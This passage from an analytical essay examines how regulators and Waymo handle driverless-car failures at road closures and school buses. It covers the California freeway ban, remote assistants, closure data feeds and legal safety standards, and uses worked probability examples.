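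In most regulation of driverless cars, officials ask what a car can do, and companies add fallbacks for scenes it may not handle. A company can keep its cars away from such scenes, let them signal a person for help, or arrange for someone to send them a message about the road ahead. Each fallback leaves the car less to interpret, but a person or system still has to recognize that the scene is unusual.

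### Keeping the cars away

The DMV cited two incidents. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo's recall documents date a three-car entry to 9 November, so either this happened twice in five days or one of the dates is wrong. The DMV also cited the 18 May entries, because the restrictions and corrections that followed them had not prevented further entries.

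Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority. Potter lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that rides began to return around 29 July after the previous pause. That was a month later than the date Waymo's recall report gave for resuming freeway driving, perhaps because the cars first drove without paying passengers. The DMV has set no timeline for lifting the new restriction, which was still in force in early December.

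A ban is a sensible first response because it protects road crews even if nobody knows yet why the cars failed. It does nothing about closed lanes and traffic officers on city streets, where Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week. Treating freeways differently makes sense because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph and much less time to correct a mistake. The order is milder than the action against Cruise, which lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

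Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It can count how often the specialist has to keep a car out of a closed lane, but the count would need to cover many closures. Even after 1,000 closures without an intervention, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet that passed 100 closures a night would enter a closed lane about once every three or four nights.

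Even a long count of past encounters wouldn't cover the "other situations" in the DMV's condition, so Waymo has to give reasons to expect its cars to drive well in scenes they haven't encountered. The DMV calls this detecting and responding, but such reasons are much of what people want when they ask whether a system understands.

### Asking a person

A Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistant when a scene is ambiguous. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving more than four million miles a week. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, or for about 340 miles of driving an hour, which is too few to steer the fleet or even watch it. Half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre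 abroad.

Waymo gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, published alongside Tesla's. Assistants can answer a question or suggest a path, usually within seconds, and the car can reject advice it calculates to be unsafe. In most cases the car resolves the question itself before anyone replies. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but at the time of the letter it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's staff can also drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

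Delay matters much more for remote steering than for answering a question about a stationary bus, because a car at 65 mph travels about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey nevertheless raised delay as a possible reason for a remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin on 12 January 2026, and asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence.

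The NTSB's preliminary account makes both explanations look unlikely. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, which had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo car.

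The question was a good one, because the law turns on exactly that fact. But one answer shouldn't always settle it. Suppose the car was 95 per cent sure from its own cameras that the signals were active, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that assistants answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the odds should be

19 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.39

or a 28 per cent chance that the signals are active. With the penalties used earlier for traffic officers, 100 points for wrongly going and 1 for wrongly waiting, the car should pass only if that chance is below about 1 per cent. A single "No" would be enough only if the car had started out less than about 33 per cent sure. Waymo hasn't published how sure this car was, or how its software weighs an assistant's answer against the cameras.

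The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It has since begun investigating another Austin case, in which a Waymo car passed a bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so companies and regulators have to decide what to change before it is published.

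Remote assistants can also be overwhelmed by requests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo wrote afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation first, and the surge in requests created a backlog.

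A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 70 assistants needs 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. Suppose also that 1,000 cars each drive for two minutes between junctions they ask about. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 500 requests a minute. Cars therefore pile up at the junctions until only 420 are moving, which generates just the 210 requests a minute that the assistants can answer. The other 580 are standing still, for nearly three minutes at a time. (Apart from the number of assistants, which dates from two months later, these figures are invented.)

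More assistants or fewer unnecessary requests from cars would shorten the queue. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A person who knows the power is out doesn't need to work out separately why each signal in the district is dark.

### Knowing when to ask

A car that sends a query about a bus's signals has at least separated what it has detected from the information it still lacks. On Brandom's account this matters, because the query identifies the fact that determines whether the car should stop or go. It also partly meets Sellars's requirement that someone who reports what they see should know how reliable such reports are.

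But a much simpler mechanism could produce the same message: an engineer could program the car to send that fixed question whenever its confidence about a school bus fell within a certain range. Testers could check for this by showing the car a bus with one broken light, or a crossing guard holding up traffic in front of a bus whose signals are off. A car with some grasp of the scene would send a question about the guard, while the simpler one would repeat its question about the signals or send nothing.

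Remote assistance can't help if a car misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty. Waymo's assistants respond only when a car contacts them and don't watch for trouble themselves. The software in the cars that drove between cones in May might have detected uncertainty, but if it had classified the lane as open, nothing would have prompted a request for help.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let m be the share of scenes that a car misreads, n the share of those misreadings that it notices and asks about, f the share of correctly read scenes that it asks about anyway, and e the share of answers that are wrong. If the car always follows the answer, the share of scenes that end in a mistake is

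m(1 − n) + mne + (1 − m)fe

The first term covers misreadings that the car never refers to an assistant, the second covers those that an assistant fails to correct, and the third covers scenes that the car read correctly until an assistant gave it wrong guidance. The table uses invented figures, with m and f both at 1 per cent.

| Misreadings the car notices | Wrong answers from assistants | Mistakes per 10,000 scenes |
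|---|---|---|
| No remote assistance | – | 100 |
| None | 2% | 102 |
| 90% | 2% | 14 |
| 90% | None | 10 |
| 99% | 2% | 5 |

Perfect assistants would reduce the mistakes from 14 to 10, but a car that detected 99 per cent of its misreadings would reduce them to 5, even with imperfect assistants. If the car detected none, remote assistance would slightly increase its mistakes, because the assistants would advise it only on scenes it had already read correctly. The Austin car, which had rightly stopped, may have received advice on such a scene.

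Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars receive help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo told the senator that the raw number of requests isn't material to judging its system. A car that rarely requests help may be very capable, or it may be failing to detect its mistakes, so Waymo has a point. The share of misreadings that a car detects would be much more informative. A company could estimate that share by finding scenes the software misread in recorded drives and checking whether the car asked for help or slowed down.

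Senator Edward J. Markey planned legislation covering where assistants work, their qualifications, delays and reporting, according to a press release from his office. Better-qualified assistants might have prevented the mistake in Austin. Only the reporting rules could reveal how often cars fail to ask for help, and only if they require more than a count of requests.

### Sending the car a message about the road

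Road authorities can publish closures as data so that cars have less to interpret. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange is a common format for this, with fields for the location, the dates and the lanes affected.

Publishing most closures can create a new problem if software treats a missing notice as evidence that the road is open. Suppose authorities publish notices for 95 per cent of closures and never for open lanes. From camera images, a car's software estimates a 90 per cent chance that a coned lane is closed, or odds of 9 to 1, but it has received no notice. Only 5 per cent of closed lanes lack a notice, compared with all open lanes, so the odds fall to 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, or a chance of about 31 per cent. In the earlier street-sweeper example, the planner stayed out of the closed lane only if the estimated chance of a closure was above 40 per cent. With that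 threshold, this car would enter the coned lane even though it had detected the cones correctly.

The calculation is correct if the figures are right, but it would make the car most likely to enter the lanes that a crew had closed without reporting it. A cautious designer would let a notice raise the estimated chance of a closure but not let a missing notice lower it. Or the designer could increase the penalty for entering a closed lane, since the crew inside has no other protection from the car.

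The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let local emergency officials send companies a message marking out an area that driverless cars must not enter. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. They must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override.

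A car at 60 mph covers two miles in two minutes, so an electronic boundary works better for a large fire than for a traffic break on a freeway. The telephone link might have helped on Interstate 280, though blocking the gap with a cruiser was probably quicker.

With these aids, an official interprets the scene and the car receives a boundary on a map, which it can follow without representing what a fire is. However, someone has to think to send the message. A city fire department probably will, but a small crew filling a hole may put out cones and start work without sending one.

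### What the law asks for

The new California rules, adopted on 28 April 2026 and taking effect in stages, also require a company to test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for a permit to run a commercial service. If a car meets a traffic officer once every 10,000 miles, as in an earlier invented example, it will meet about five in each 50,000 miles. A car that misread 45 per cent of officers would still have a 5 per cent chance of reading all five correctly.

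The mileage requirement therefore shows very little about rare scenes. The rules also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe. In it, a company could explain why success with one officer should carry over to another. According to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, a draft of the rules allowed the DMV to consult outside experts about these arguments, which matters because the company picks the evidence.

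When one of a company's cars commits a moving violation, police can send the company a notice of noncompliance. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed, locations or operation in certain weather. Its November order against Waymo imposed such a restriction.

Other standards list the scenes that a car must handle. In 2016 NHTSA recommended 28 driving behaviours drawn up by California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. They include responding to work zones, following directions from police officers and construction workers, and responding to members of the public directing traffic after a crash. Waymo reproduced the list in its 2017 safety report. Nine years later, its two November recalls concerned closed lanes and people directing traffic.

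The list was non-binding guidance and covered the right scenes, but it set no obvious standard for passing an item such as "follow a construction worker". A company could meet that item with a worker in a clean vest on an empty test track. The test would be much better if it varied the worker's clothing, sign and position, and included a passer-by who waves.

A legal standard can also specify how safely a vehicle must drive instead of which scenes it must handle. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is more demanding than Waymo's crash comparison, which includes drunk and distracted human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

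British law already judges people by a similar standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a court deciding whether someone drove carelessly considers both what the driver should have been aware of and what they are shown to have known. If a driver noticed that a lane was closed and entered it anyway, that knowledge counts against them.

Of the standards described here, that rule comes closest to testing what the driver understood. It is about people, but if applied to software it would distinguish a car that missed the cones from one that detected the closure but gave it too little weight. A court would need the car's internal records to tell which had happened.

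United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, forbids systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Waymo's 24 entries into closed lanes would not have breached that clause, since none led to a collision. The regulation also requires systems to be free of unreasonable risk, and a car driving at speed past road workers could fail that requirement even if it hit no one.

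### What each account would recommend

Someone who holds the behavioural account of understanding would want the DMV to choose the test scenes itself, keep them secret until the day of the test, and count failures per closure. Someone who holds the internal-model account would also want the DMV to ask what the car predicted in each scene, as NHTSA did in its school-bus inquiry. A car that stays out of a closed lane passes the test even if it predicted that nobody could be in the lane, but it may fail when there is more reason to enter.

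Brandom's account suggests testing what the car does with reasons. A tester could check whether the car still stops for the next flagger after one releases it, and whether it asks again if an assistant answers "No" while the stop arm is plainly out. These tests don't require settling whether the car really has concepts.

Smith would presumably have wanted people to make the judgments. Remote assistance seems to allow that, but an assistant who spends a few seconds on each question, for cars in several cities, has little chance to exercise judgment as Smith meant it. California's noncompliance notices may do more to address the concern about having something to lose. Even if nothing matters to the cars, a company whose fleet accumulates violations risks losing its permit.

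Searle's supporters could back every rule described here for safety reasons. They would object only if a company claimed that passing the tests proved its cars had minds.

All five groups could support the November order, because a car in a closed lane endangers the crew no matter which theory of understanding one accepts. They could also agree on what Waymo should show before the DMV lifts the order, including how often its cars detect that they may have misread a freeway scene and whether the cars slow down before anyone responds to their request for help.
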